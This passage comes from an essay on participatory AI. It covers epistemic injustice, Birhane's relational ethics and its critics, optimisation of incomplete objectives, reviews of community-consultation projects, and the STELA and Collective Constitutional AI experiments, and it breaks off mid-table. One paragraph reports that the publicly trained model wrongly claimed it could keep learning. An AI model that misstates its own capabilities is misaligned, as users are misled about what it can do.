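# Participatory AI: giving affected communities a voice in AI development and governance

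## Why affected communities should have a voice: the theoretical arguments

Participatory AI covers practices that involve people other than the developers in designing, building, evaluating or governing artificial intelligence. For example, a hospital might have patients help to decide how a triage tool will rank them, or a company might ask members of the public to write rules for its chatbot. Advocates care most about affected communities, the groups of people who bear the consequences of an AI system whether or not they use it. These include prisoners whose parole depends on a risk score from software that the parole board uses.

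The case for participation starts from the complaint that a narrow group makes the decisions. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021) writes in *Algorithmic injustice* that elite, Western, able-bodied white men dominate computing and data science, and that most of the knowledge these fields produce reflects that group's concerns. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, among others, have made a similar charge against AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing harm. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a November 2023 meeting at Stanford, where the researcher Shazeda Ahmed described AI safety as an "epistemic culture" with its own terminology and source texts. She traced its close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to people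 in the far future) and the online rationalist movement. She thought these ties had helped the field grow and spread information. One of the field's main venues, the AI Alignment Forum, accepts contributions only from people its moderators judge to be experts. Marie-Therese Png told the same meeting that people in the Global South, whose cheap labour AI developers rely on, often have no part in assessing AI systems.

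A narrow group can make decisions that serve everyone well. Few patients, for example, want a vote on how surgeons stitch wounds. The case for giving affected communities a voice in AI therefore has to explain what goes wrong when they are absent.

### Wronging someone as a knower

Epistemic exclusion means leaving people out of producing knowledge and making decisions, so that what they know does not count. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, quotes the philosopher Kristie Dotson's stricter definition, "an unwarranted infringement on the epistemic agency of knowers". Epistemic agency here is the ability to take part in producing knowledge and, where necessary, in revising a community's shared concepts. The definition needs the word "unwarranted" because every inquiry leaves somebody out.

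The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the best-known account of the wrong involved, which she calls epistemic injustice. One of its two forms, testimonial injustice, occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes its example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murder, but the victim's father dismisses her by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He means well and may not notice that he is using his position as a man to silence her. The hearer loses knowledge, and the speaker is wronged even if nothing else follows.

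An AI version arises in American medicine, where prescription drug monitoring programmes score patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, describes a conflict in which the score indicates a high risk, the patient says the opposite, and the prescriber has to weigh one against the other. Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and a doctor who sides with the score may have none, but prejudice can enter through the score's inputs. According to Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, these include the distance a patient travels, the number of specialists she consults, how she pays, and any history of crime or sexual abuse. Rural patients travel further, and seriously ill ones see more specialists. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative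 AI*, add that when an algorithm is involved, people give the speaker too little credibility and the machine too much. Some patients do mislead their doctors, and a score with a proven record would deserve weight. The dominant product, NarxCare, had no such public record when Pozzi wrote, because its maker did not disclose the data sources and outsiders could not validate the results.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs earlier, when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves someone unable to make sense of her experience or explain it to others. Fricker's standard case is a woman who is sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" exists. Pozzi applies the idea to AI through the case of Kathryn, a young woman with endometriosis who went into hospital in severe pain. The hospital gave her opioids, then discharged her a couple of days later without explanation, and her gynaecologist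 stopped treating her. Kathryn did not know that software had given her a risk score, or that the score was very high. Pozzi argues that the software had fixed the meaning of "high risk" in a way that neither doctor nor patient could inspect or contest. This may not be quite the gap Fricker describes, since Kathryn had words for her pain and lacked a fact about a computer system. The argument works better for what would have happened if she had learned of the score, because nobody treating her could have told her what it was based on.

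Dotson adds contributory injustice, in which a marginalised group has already developed the concepts it needs but dominant groups refuse to adopt them. Participation would have to address each kind of injustice differently. A patient who is disbelieved needs a fair hearing. People who have no name for their problem need time together to find one, which a questionnaire with fixed answers will not give them. Where a group has the concepts but others ignore them, more consultation may only lead to the group being ignored again.

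The usual fairness tests may also miss these wrongs. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, model testimonial injustice as the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility she receives. They argue that such gaps can persist in a system that satisfies standard fairness constraints, because those constraints were designed to address things like error rates rather than credibility.

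### Birhane's relational ethics

Fricker brought these ideas into mainstream analytic philosophy. Kay and colleagues note that critics say she gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her. Birhane draws on those scholars directly. Her relational ethics is based on relationships and context, and starts from the people who suffer the most harm.

Birhane opens the paper by contrasting two views of knowledge. In the rational view, which she traces through Plato, Descartes and Newton, the knower stands apart from the world and uses reason to find what holds regardless of time and place. She argues that data science inherited this view. An analyst decides what is worth measuring, strips away context while cleaning the data, and then treats the result as a neutral picture of the world. In the relational view, people and their knowledge develop through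 relationships with others, so it matters who the knower is.

Birhane draws the relational view from several traditions. From Afro-feminist thought she takes Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between knowledge, which comes from books, and wisdom, which comes from living through something. Collins holds that people work out claims to knowledge in dialogue with their community, and that distant statistics do not outrank a person's experience. In Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, a person comes into being through other people, an idea often shortened to "I am because we are." Enactive cognitive scientists treat thinking as something living bodies do as they engage with their surroundings. Hanne De Jaegher, a proponent of this approach, compares knowing to loving, arguing that neither happens from a neutral distance.

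Birhane sets out four tenets. The first, that knowing centres on human relations, is the basis of the argument about affected communities. The second is that bias is not a deviation from some correct description that repairing a dataset could permanently remove, since a tool that works equally well on everyone can still be used to punish or surveil them. The third is that understanding matters more than prediction, so an analyst who finds a pattern should ask what history produced it before using it to forecast. The fourth is that data science alters society, because sorting people into categories such as "employable" or "criminal" creates opportunities for some and denies them to others.

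Birhane argues that people at the margins of society suffer a disproportionate share of the harm from algorithmic systems and, because they live with that harm, are better placed than privileged designers to recognise it. She concludes that the search for any solution should start from them. A developer who took this approach would ask what a tool is for, who gains from it and who suffers, instead of asking how to make a dataset representative. Birhane distinguishes her proposal from ordinary participatory design, which she thinks often neglects people at the margins and avoids questions of power. She acknowledges that the paper offers critique and not solutions, and it does not explain whom to invite or what to do when they disagree. *Power to the People?*, which she later wrote with other colleagues, examines participation itself.

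Birhane supports the premise of unequal harm with measurements and the premise of superior recognition with philosophical arguments about lived experience. One of the measurements, by Wilson and colleagues, found that systems for detecting pedestrians make more errors with dark-skinned people. This finding fits the second premise badly, because people crossing a road cannot perceive that a detector misses people like them more often than it misses others. Researchers learned this by comparing error rates. Birhane concedes the general point when she writes that algorithmic harms may be secondary effects, "invisible to designers and communities alike". She considers how to surface them a difficult question that communities and data workers must keep negotiating.

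That leaves the narrower but still useful claim that people are good witnesses to harms they experience directly, such as a benefit that stops or a doctor who no longer listens. They have no special view of harms that appear only in aggregate. The phrase "start from them" could also mean three different things. Unequal harm is a reason to give these people's welfare priority, even if they have no special knowledge. Their better view of some harms is a reason to treat their testimony as evidence. Giving them the power to decide needs a further argument, because a person can be right that a tool hurts her and wrong about how to fix it.

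### The objections of St Johns and Táíwò

In *Against Relationality*, a reply to Birhane in the Stanford journal *GRACE*, Mimi St Johns accepts that Western rationality has long been entangled with colonialism but rejects the alternative Birhane proposes. She first argues that "lived experience" is itself a Western idea, which goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey's term *Erlebnis*. This objection does little to weaken Birhane's case, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is sound. Birhane also counts the Russian thinker Mikhail Bakhtin among her own sources and says that the line between rational and relational approaches is fuzzy.

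St Johns makes a stronger point when she argues that lived experience does not belong to any one political position. Ernst Jünger, who attacked liberal democracy in Weimar Germany, wrote a 1922 book about war as an inner experience. Appealing to experience is not enough to determine whose experience should count. A defender of Birhane can reply that Birhane selects people by the harm they suffer, not by how intensely they feel, so Jünger gets no priority. But someone then has to establish who suffers most by comparing groups, usually with numbers.

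St Johns's remaining objection is that ethics built mainly on lived experience loses the use of statistics and any baseline by which certain acts are always wrong. Without statistics, she argues, nobody could defend the claim that Black women face the highest rate of pregnancy complications. Birhane, however, says that her position is "not a call to relativism" but an objection to final answers, and her paper treats the welfare of the most vulnerable as something like a fixed standard throughout. She also cites statistical studies to support her premise about unequal harm. Bayrau and Chinganga, in *Introduction to GRACE’s Discussion of Abeba Birhane’s “Algorithmic Injustice”*, read her as urging distance from Western rationality, not its removal. They admit that, as African scientists who benefit from Bayesian methods, they struggle to separate relational ethics from the rationality it criticises.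 On their reading, experience and measurement can correct each other, and much of St Johns's case no longer holds.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò is more sympathetic but raises a harder problem in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. He accepts the core of standpoint epistemology, the view that social position shapes what people know and gives marginalised people an advantage with some kinds of knowledge. But he criticises the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the relevant group. People reach the rooms where decisions are made through a long process of selection, and they differ systematically from those who do not get there. Táíwò uses himself as the example. American immigration law favoured skilled workers like his Nigerian parents, which helps to explain his advanced school classes and, later, his university career. A journalist once offered to hand him a story because he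 is Black and she is not. She was picturing a low-income community, but the same background that made her likely to call him also set him apart from the people in it.

Táíwò argues that this kind of deference serves elite capture, in which the most advantaged members of a group control its agenda and resources. An AI company that filled an advisory panel through universities and well-connected charities would run this risk. An online consultation would exclude people without internet access, who by Táíwò's figure made up 44 per cent of the world's population when he wrote. He also doubts that suffering teaches reliably. "Oppression is not a prep school", he writes, and he cites the standpoint theorists' own "achievement thesis", which holds that social position only puts a person in a position to know, and that knowledge takes deliberate, shared effort. This bears on Birhane's second premise,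 which moves rather quickly from living with harm to recognising it.

Defenders can reply that hearing from an unrepresentative member of an affected community is usually better than hearing from none. Táíwò himself grants that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. Organisers can also reduce the selection effect by choosing participants by lot, paying them for their time and travelling to them, although the organisers still choose the question.

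Táíwò's own alternative is also a form of participation, as the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, illustrates. In April 2014 the city switched its water supply to the Flint River, and within about a month residents were reporting discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Kay and colleagues treat this response as a clear case of testimonial injustice. Without waiting for officials to believe them, residents worked with outside scientists and gave sample kits to their neighbours. Residents had noticed the problem first, but lead has no smell, and it took laboratory tests to expose the contamination. Táíwò credits the campaign with helping to force a $600 million settlement, while stressing that the money does not undo the harm. The campaign worked because affected people chose the question and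 had access to the means of answering it.

### The argument from optimisation

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, offers an argument that rests on a mathematical result rather than a theory of lived experience. The result concerns machines that pursue an incomplete version of what their owner wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by *L* attributes, each of which the owner values. A constraint limits what is feasible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine's proxy objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

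The paper's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts, and raise its score, so the state would not be final. A further theorem gives conditions under which the owner's total utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, this happens when each extra unit of a counted attribute is worth less than the last and some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. In the paper's example, a recommender system has four sources of value: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Its designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Overall value rises for a while before it falls, so early results would look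 like success.

At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the model's one person with many concerns as many people who each care about something different. The mathematics stays the same, and Valenzuela and Harding report that the people whose concern the objective omits end up worse off than before.

In a hypothetical example of the mechanism, three groups share a budget of 10. Each group's welfare is the square root of its share, so returns diminish.

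| Allocation | Shares | Welfare of groups 1 and 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4, 3, 3 | 3.73 | 5.46 |
| Optimise for groups 1 and 2 only | 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Same, but hold group 3 at its starting share | 3.5, 3.5, 3 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Optimise for all three | 3.33 each | 3.65 | 5.48 |

An optimiser that counts only the first two groups raises their combined welfare from 3.73 to 4.47, but total welfare falls from 5.46 to 4.47 because the third group loses everything. The third group's loss is more dependable than the fall in total welfare. If the starting shares had been 9, 0.5 and 0.5, total welfare would have risen slightly, from 4.41 to 4.47, and the third group would still have ended with nothing.

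The result is weaker when groups' interests align. Suppose groups 2 and 3 share a water supply, so that any money spent on one also benefits the other. Moving from a split of 6 and 4 to one of 5 and 5 is then best for groups 1 and 2 combined, and it raises group 3's welfare from 2 to 2.24 even though nobody counted that group. Members of the workshop audience made the more general point that there may be ways to avoid the conclusion if the features are not assumed to be independent. The argument is therefore strongest where groups compete, as they do for places in a ranking, and weakest where they share a good.

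Even at its strongest, this argument shows only that people's interests must count, which doesn't require them to take part. In the table's third row, the optimiser leaves group 3 alone and total welfare rises without anyone being consulted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose this remedy but warn that it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises, which doesn't require participation either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy comes closer, since a human watches what the machine does and revises its objective at regular intervals or switches it off. But the human in their model already knows what she values, and for many groups at once, a regulator with good survey data could fill that role.

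The table assumes that whoever writes the objective knows there are three groups. Developers may leave a group out because they lack a concept for the harm it suffers, or because they discount the people who report that harm, and then even a well-meaning count will miss the group. Fricker and Birhane give a reason, which the mathematics does not, to think that the people left out are the ones likely to notice the omission. That reason applies only to harms those people can perceive. For harms they can't, such as the pedestrian detector's unequal error rates, an audit would serve them better than a seat on a panel.

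## What participatory projects have achieved in practice

People in power have long invited others to take part in decisions without letting them change the outcome. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial administrators governed through local chiefs so that their orders carried local authority. In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, Scandinavian researchers pursued "workplace democracy", which was meant to give workers more control over pay and tasks, and helped unions bargain over new technology. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same decades, mainly to make better office products at lower cost. Employees who took part might get a better product but were unlikely to gain any power.

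Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) ranks participatory projects by how much power they give people. At the bottom, according to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), officials instruct people to support a decision or manipulate them into supporting it. In the middle, which Arnstein calls tokenism, officials ask for people's views but give them little weight. At the top, citizens share the final decision, hold delegated authority over it or control it outright. Critics call it participation-washing when organisers present a process as participatory but give participants little or no influence. The ladder ranks only power, so a project's place on it does not show whether the resulting system works well.

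Birhane and her co-authors sort AI projects by purpose, into three overlapping modes.

| Mode | What participants typically do | What they can question |
|---|---|---|
| Improving performance | Label, enter or clean data in roles that developers define | Little beyond their own task |
| Improving process | Give feedback, join focus groups or co-design workshops | How the product works, within the developers' goals |
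| Collective exploration | Set the agenda and share in decisions at every stage | Anything, including whether to build the system |

People who label data may not know what the finished system is for. Collective exploration avoids that problem but takes a lot of time and money. Birhane and colleagues say this approach is rare in AI, where researchers prize efficiency and record scores.

### Three projects and who gained from them

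Masakhane is an online community that works on language technology for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part, with no entry requirements. They moved between tasks such as translating, annotating and building models, and voted on meeting agendas. Their machine translation project produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Speakers of those languages gained research that others had neglected. Birhane and colleagues warn that a company with more data and computing power could use the results in its own products and keep the profits, but they do not document a case of this.

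Work on African languages has continued to attract funding. The LINGUA Africa programme has chosen projects with uses in health, farming and justice, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026). A list of grants does not show whether Masakhane's benchmarks helped attract this funding, or who will own what the projects produce.

Māori speakers in New Zealand, by contrast, kept control of their language data. In 2018, through a project called Te Hiku, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in 10 days, enough to build spell-checkers and speech recognition. The community then refused to share the data with companies, arguing that developers with no connection to the language would end up shaping its future. It insisted that Māori people should build any tools based on the recordings and be the main beneficiaries. Birhane and colleagues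 admire this arrangement, and it does prevent the kind of appropriation that threatens Masakhane. But a community that keeps its data to itself has to find its own engineers and computing power, and Birhane and colleagues give no results for any tool the speakers built.

The third case, the Data Cards Playbook, is a set of templates and group activities for documenting datasets. It gives developers and others who use a dataset a clearer account of what it contains. The people described in the data may benefit from a more accurate system, but they get no say in its purpose. Better documentation could equally improve a computer vision system that a government uses against refugees.

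Birhane and colleagues acknowledge the limits of participation. Organisers can co-opt it, as the colonial administrators did. Invitations tend to miss the worst-off, who may have low literacy, little spare time or no link to the right networks. Benefits such as new skills, social ties and a sense of empowerment appear slowly and are hard to measure. They also argue that participation run by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, because citizens have a right to hold their government to account, while participants in a company's workshop have no such right over the company. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so they were warning against treating consultations by firms like their employers as a substitute for law.

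### How much influence participants usually get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and draws on interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 took their input on the model itself, such as which features it used. None let them rule out AI as the solution. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that asked participants for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

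Interviewees blamed short deadlines, limited funding and targets set by management. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that a token process can reinforce existing inequalities or take the place of a better one. They also found teams using substitutes for the people affected, with educators standing in for children and technology workers speaking for demographic groups they belonged to. Some teams trained models on participants' stated preferences and let the models vote for them. In one such project, many participants' priorities changed a great deal during the questioning, so it was unclear which preferences the model should represent.

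The reviewers found no project in which participants could rule out using AI, but this is partly a result of how they chose their papers. They searched for work on designing AI systems, so they would probably have missed a team that dropped AI on its participants' advice. The low figures for participants' influence over purpose and models are better evidence, because the search did not exclude projects that gave participants more influence.

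Recruitment follows a similar pattern. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects. Researchers usually started the process, and they most often recruited a system's users or the workers who supplied and labelled its data. One project that built a tool for healthcare workers left out patients. The sample draws partly on the earlier review, so the findings are not fully independent. Still, they suggest that people who are affected by a system but do not use it, whose absence worries advocates most, are among the least likely to be invited.

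A newer collection, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), looks more encouraging. It catalogues 131 projects and classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and only 6 as public consultation. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 projects, but helped to train the model in just 16. However, Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excluded many of the weak consultations that the 2023 review counted. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and warns against reading the catalogue as a census. Comparing the two collections therefore cannot show that practice improved between 2023 and 2026.

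### The legibility trap

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) propose a "legibility trap" to explain why agencies keep consulting people and then deploy much the same system. The term builds on the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify society into categories that officials can administer. An agency has to account for its consultations, so it counts attendance and sorts comments under headings it chose before anyone spoke. A worry about data security fits under one of these headings, but a demand not to deploy the system at all does not, so the strongest objections can vanish from the record even when every official acts in good faith.

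Pandey and Saxena tested this idea on 22 documents from three American cases, comparing official texts with what community groups had said elsewhere. The first case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which since August 2016 has scored families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority and listed six meetings about the project. It named outside "stakeholders" such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but none of the documents shows affected families taking part. Brown and colleagues (2019) had recorded families objecting to the treatment of poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but no official document lists this among the points the county considered. The county's ethics reviewers concentrated on whether the tool was accurate.

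Cheng and colleagues (2022), cited by Pandey and Saxena, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. Frontline staff reduced the disparity to 9 per cent by using their own judgement. They could do this because, unlike the families, they had the authority to depart from the score.

In 2017, without public input or the city council's approval, Detroit police signed a contract to add facial recognition to their Project Green Light surveillance programme. Opponents spoke at several council hearings. At one, on 29 September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended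 the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racism as just one preference among several. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a vote before police acquire new surveillance technology, but police can bypass these steps in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

The Allegheny case supports the theory better than the Detroit case does. The families' objection does not appear in the county's documents, whereas Petty's reached the council and the press before the council voted against her. Tate may have understood her point and disagreed with it. The method also calls for caution, because the two researchers coded the documents themselves, using categories derived from their theory, and reported no measure of how often they agreed. They acknowledge that deciding what is missing from a record takes judgement.

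Some objections may be lost before anyone writes them down. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Most had sincere ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions influenced which concerns they thought required action. They built some concerns into the technology and narrowed or postponed others. If this is common, fuller minutes and better comment forms would not be enough to preserve people's objections.

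Oakland, California, is Pandey and Saxena's partial exception. Residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in January 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. A later ordinance stops the council from approving surveillance technology until it has considered the commission's recommendation. The council must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Pandey and Saxena credit four features:

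- The law made refusal possible before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

The commission could still only make recommendations, and elected councillors made the decision. On Arnstein's ladder, this is closer to compulsory consultation than to citizen control. Enforcement was also weak. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to supply documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue its requests.

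### Proposals for binding participation

Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have legal backing, so that affected people can do more than advise. They argue that real control would include the power to refuse a system. They are partly answering the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who objects that participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. He thinks such costs need a special justification, such as coercion, and that AI is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive. Maas and Moreno Inglés respond that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI in medicine, finance or the courts. This idea of coercion is so broad that it would also cover electricity. Himmelreich's narrower test already covers police surveillance and child-welfare investigations, so the case for binding participation is strongest there and much weaker for a film recommender.

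*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes making participation binding through a "participation ledger", a digital record that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test that engineers can rerun. For example, if residents noticed that an urban design tool left wheelchair-accessible paths out of its images, developers would log the complaint, the fix and a test for the fault. If a later version failed the test, an authorised community representative could issue a voucher to pause that function. Contributors could also earn credits when their tests caught new faults, and an organisation might convert those credits into pay. Mushkani has checked the data format on sample entries but has not tried the ledger in a working public service. The vouchers would bind only organisations that had accepted them, such as through a contract.

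*Resourced Authority* (2026) goes further than the ledger by tying permission to computing power. An AI agent would need a signed licence to run, and affected people would decide whether to grant it, under quorum rules meant to stop a small group from taking over. These rules matter because a body with a veto is a more attractive target for the elite capture Táíwò describes than a focus group is.

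Pandey and Saxena reply that legal force is necessary but not enough. If the law requires an agency to engage the public, the agency must prove that it did, so it will favour the kinds of engagement that are easy to prove. This criticism applies especially to the ledger, which ties contributions to changes in a system and so has no obvious place for a demand that nobody build the system. Mushkani concedes that organisations might fill in the ledger's fields without giving up any power.

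The reply is stronger against some laws than others. An agency can meet a duty to consult by counting meetings, but a rule that forbids a purchase without outside approval can stop it even if the meetings are poorly documented. Pandey and Saxena's own advice relies heavily on law, including procurement conditions, rights of access to records and independent oversight bodies. They also recommend funding for community reviewers, which Oakland's commission lacked. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should involve people when they commission and buy a system, because participants have little power to change basic choices later. Opponents in Detroit, for example, had to fight a contract that was already in force.

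### What would have happened without participation

A project's success does not show how much participation contributed to it. Other researchers might have produced translation benchmarks for African languages a few years after Masakhane did. Residents who were organised enough to win Oakland's ordinance might have restrained their police by other means, such as elections or lawsuits. Twenty-five jurisdictions had passed similar laws by 2021, so researchers could compare how surveillance purchases changed after the laws passed with how they changed in similar cities without such laws. They would still need to separate the effect of the law from that of the activism behind it.

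The Allegheny figures come closest to such a comparison, because they compare the algorithm's recommendations with the decisions workers made with its help. But they measure how trained staff used their discretion, not what would have changed if families had helped design the tool or had been able to reject it.

Published cases are also a skewed sample, because projects with communications staff or a duty to report are easier to find. Mushkani's catalogue has an end date for only 29 of its 131 entries, so it shows little about how long participation lasts or why it stops. Birhane and colleagues add that a crude cost-benefit test may miss gains in confidence or shared knowledge. Such gains can be real, but the organiser of a token consultation can claim them just as easily, and without a comparison nobody can disprove the claim.

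## Experiments that put people's views into language models

Most of the projects described so far concerned systems with a single purpose, such as scoring families or recognising faces. Chatbots have many uses, and developers settle much of their behaviour during training. The model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, the developer uses their choices to build a scoring system, and the model learns to produce answers that score highly. In constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons instead, using a written list of principles called a constitution. One such principle is "Choose the response that least invades privacy." Outsiders can therefore supply preferences, write principles or help to test the finished model.

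Collecting preferences from a wider range of people does not guarantee that a minority will influence the result. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference datasets assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Each answer usually gets a single score for all raters. If nine raters in ten prefer answer A, A scores higher, and a model trained to maximise the score will tend to give A every time. Written principles at least allow people in the minority to explain their objections.

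### STELA's focus groups

Google DeepMind tried this with people from four groups that have a history of marginalisation in the United States. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight video discussions held between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 participants, who identified as women, Latina/o/x, African American or Southeast Asian. Each participant received $150.

Participants discussed conversations that other people had selected. Experts on hate speech listed themes for each group, and a language model generated hundreds of sample exchanges. The researchers then picked six to ten per session that seemed neither plainly harmless nor plainly toxic, but they also asked each community's first group what was missing and used the replies when choosing samples for the second group. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts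 checked that the wording was faithful.

The discussions brought out knowledge that a vote would probably have missed. In one sample, a chatbot explained the "digital divide" by saying that African Americans are less likely to have computers and internet access for socio-economic reasons. A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored state administrations that "don't provide the same services to black schools". The Southeast Asian group discussed a chatbot that wrongly seemed certain a student could not get a scholarship. One member worried that such an answer could put someone off higher education.

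Bergman and colleagues sorted the STELA rules and three sets written by developers into ten categories. Rules against harmful or threatening content made up 11 per cent of the STELA rules, compared with 30 per cent for Anthropic's Claude, 38 per cent for DeepMind's Sparrow and 73 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Rules on impartiality made up 21 per cent of the STELA set and no more than 4 per cent of any developer's. The STELA rules did not mention human rights or threats to humanity's survival, but the samples concerned offensive speech about each group, so this is weak evidence of what participants thought about those subjects.

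The team did not train a model on the rules, and says it is not yet known whether they would reduce harm better than a developer's rules. It also did not settle who should make the final decision. Another group of reviewers checked the rules against the law and human rights principles, but the team left their feedback out of the published version. Bergman and colleagues nevertheless argue that experts may need to overrule a community whose preferences conflict with other people's rights.

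### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, trained a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race, and they screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI.

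The researchers wrote 21 statements proposing rules to start the process. Participants voted on statements through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups, and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and submissions that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution could not give the model that ability. They then merged and reworded the most widely supported statements into 75 principles.

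About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. STELA's participants had also asked for impartiality. Because the two projects recruited differently and used different methods, it is less likely that either method alone produced this result.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the standard model. On a test that uses ambiguous questions to detect stereotyped answers, the public model showed slightly less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They seem to have slightly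 preferred the standard model for harmlessness, though the difference was barely significant and the paper labels it inconsistently.

The public process revealed that Anthropic's staff had not written a principle about disability. They could have written one without asking the public, so the experiment does not show that participation was necessary for the improvement. Anthropic reports in its Claude 3 model card (2024) that it added a principle on disability rights drawn from this research.

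Other principles had effects that participants may not have wanted. For example, participants had approved of an AI that learns from its mistakes. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and described continuous improvement, while the standard model correctly answered that it could not. Participants had not seen examples of how a principle might change an answer, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing them such examples as an improvement. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle.

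### How the voting rule treats a minority

Suppose a minority of 10 per cent of voters all oppose a principle and 80 per cent of the other voters support it. Overall support is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so the principle passes a 70 per cent threshold despite the minority's unanimous opposition. A rule that requires 70 per cent support within every cluster of like-minded voters would block the principle if the minority formed its own cluster. If the minority were spread evenly across the clusters, support would be 72 per cent in each one and the principle would still pass.

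Huang and colleagues used a stricter rule called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two clusters according to how they voted across all the statements. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first cluster that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

GAC = P(agree | cluster A) × P(agree | cluster B)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent support in each cluster if support is equal in both. A bare majority would have fallen far short of this, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority".

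The principle with 72 per cent support would fail under this rule no matter which clusters its opponents were in. A more popular principle could still pass even if the whole minority objected. The table below gives hypothetical scores for both. Where there are two mixed clusters, it uses the sizes in the paper's chart, 708 and 386, although these add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported.

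| Where the opposing 10 per cent fall | Score if 80% of the rest agree | Score if 95% of the rest agree |
|---|---|---|
| In a cluster of their own | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
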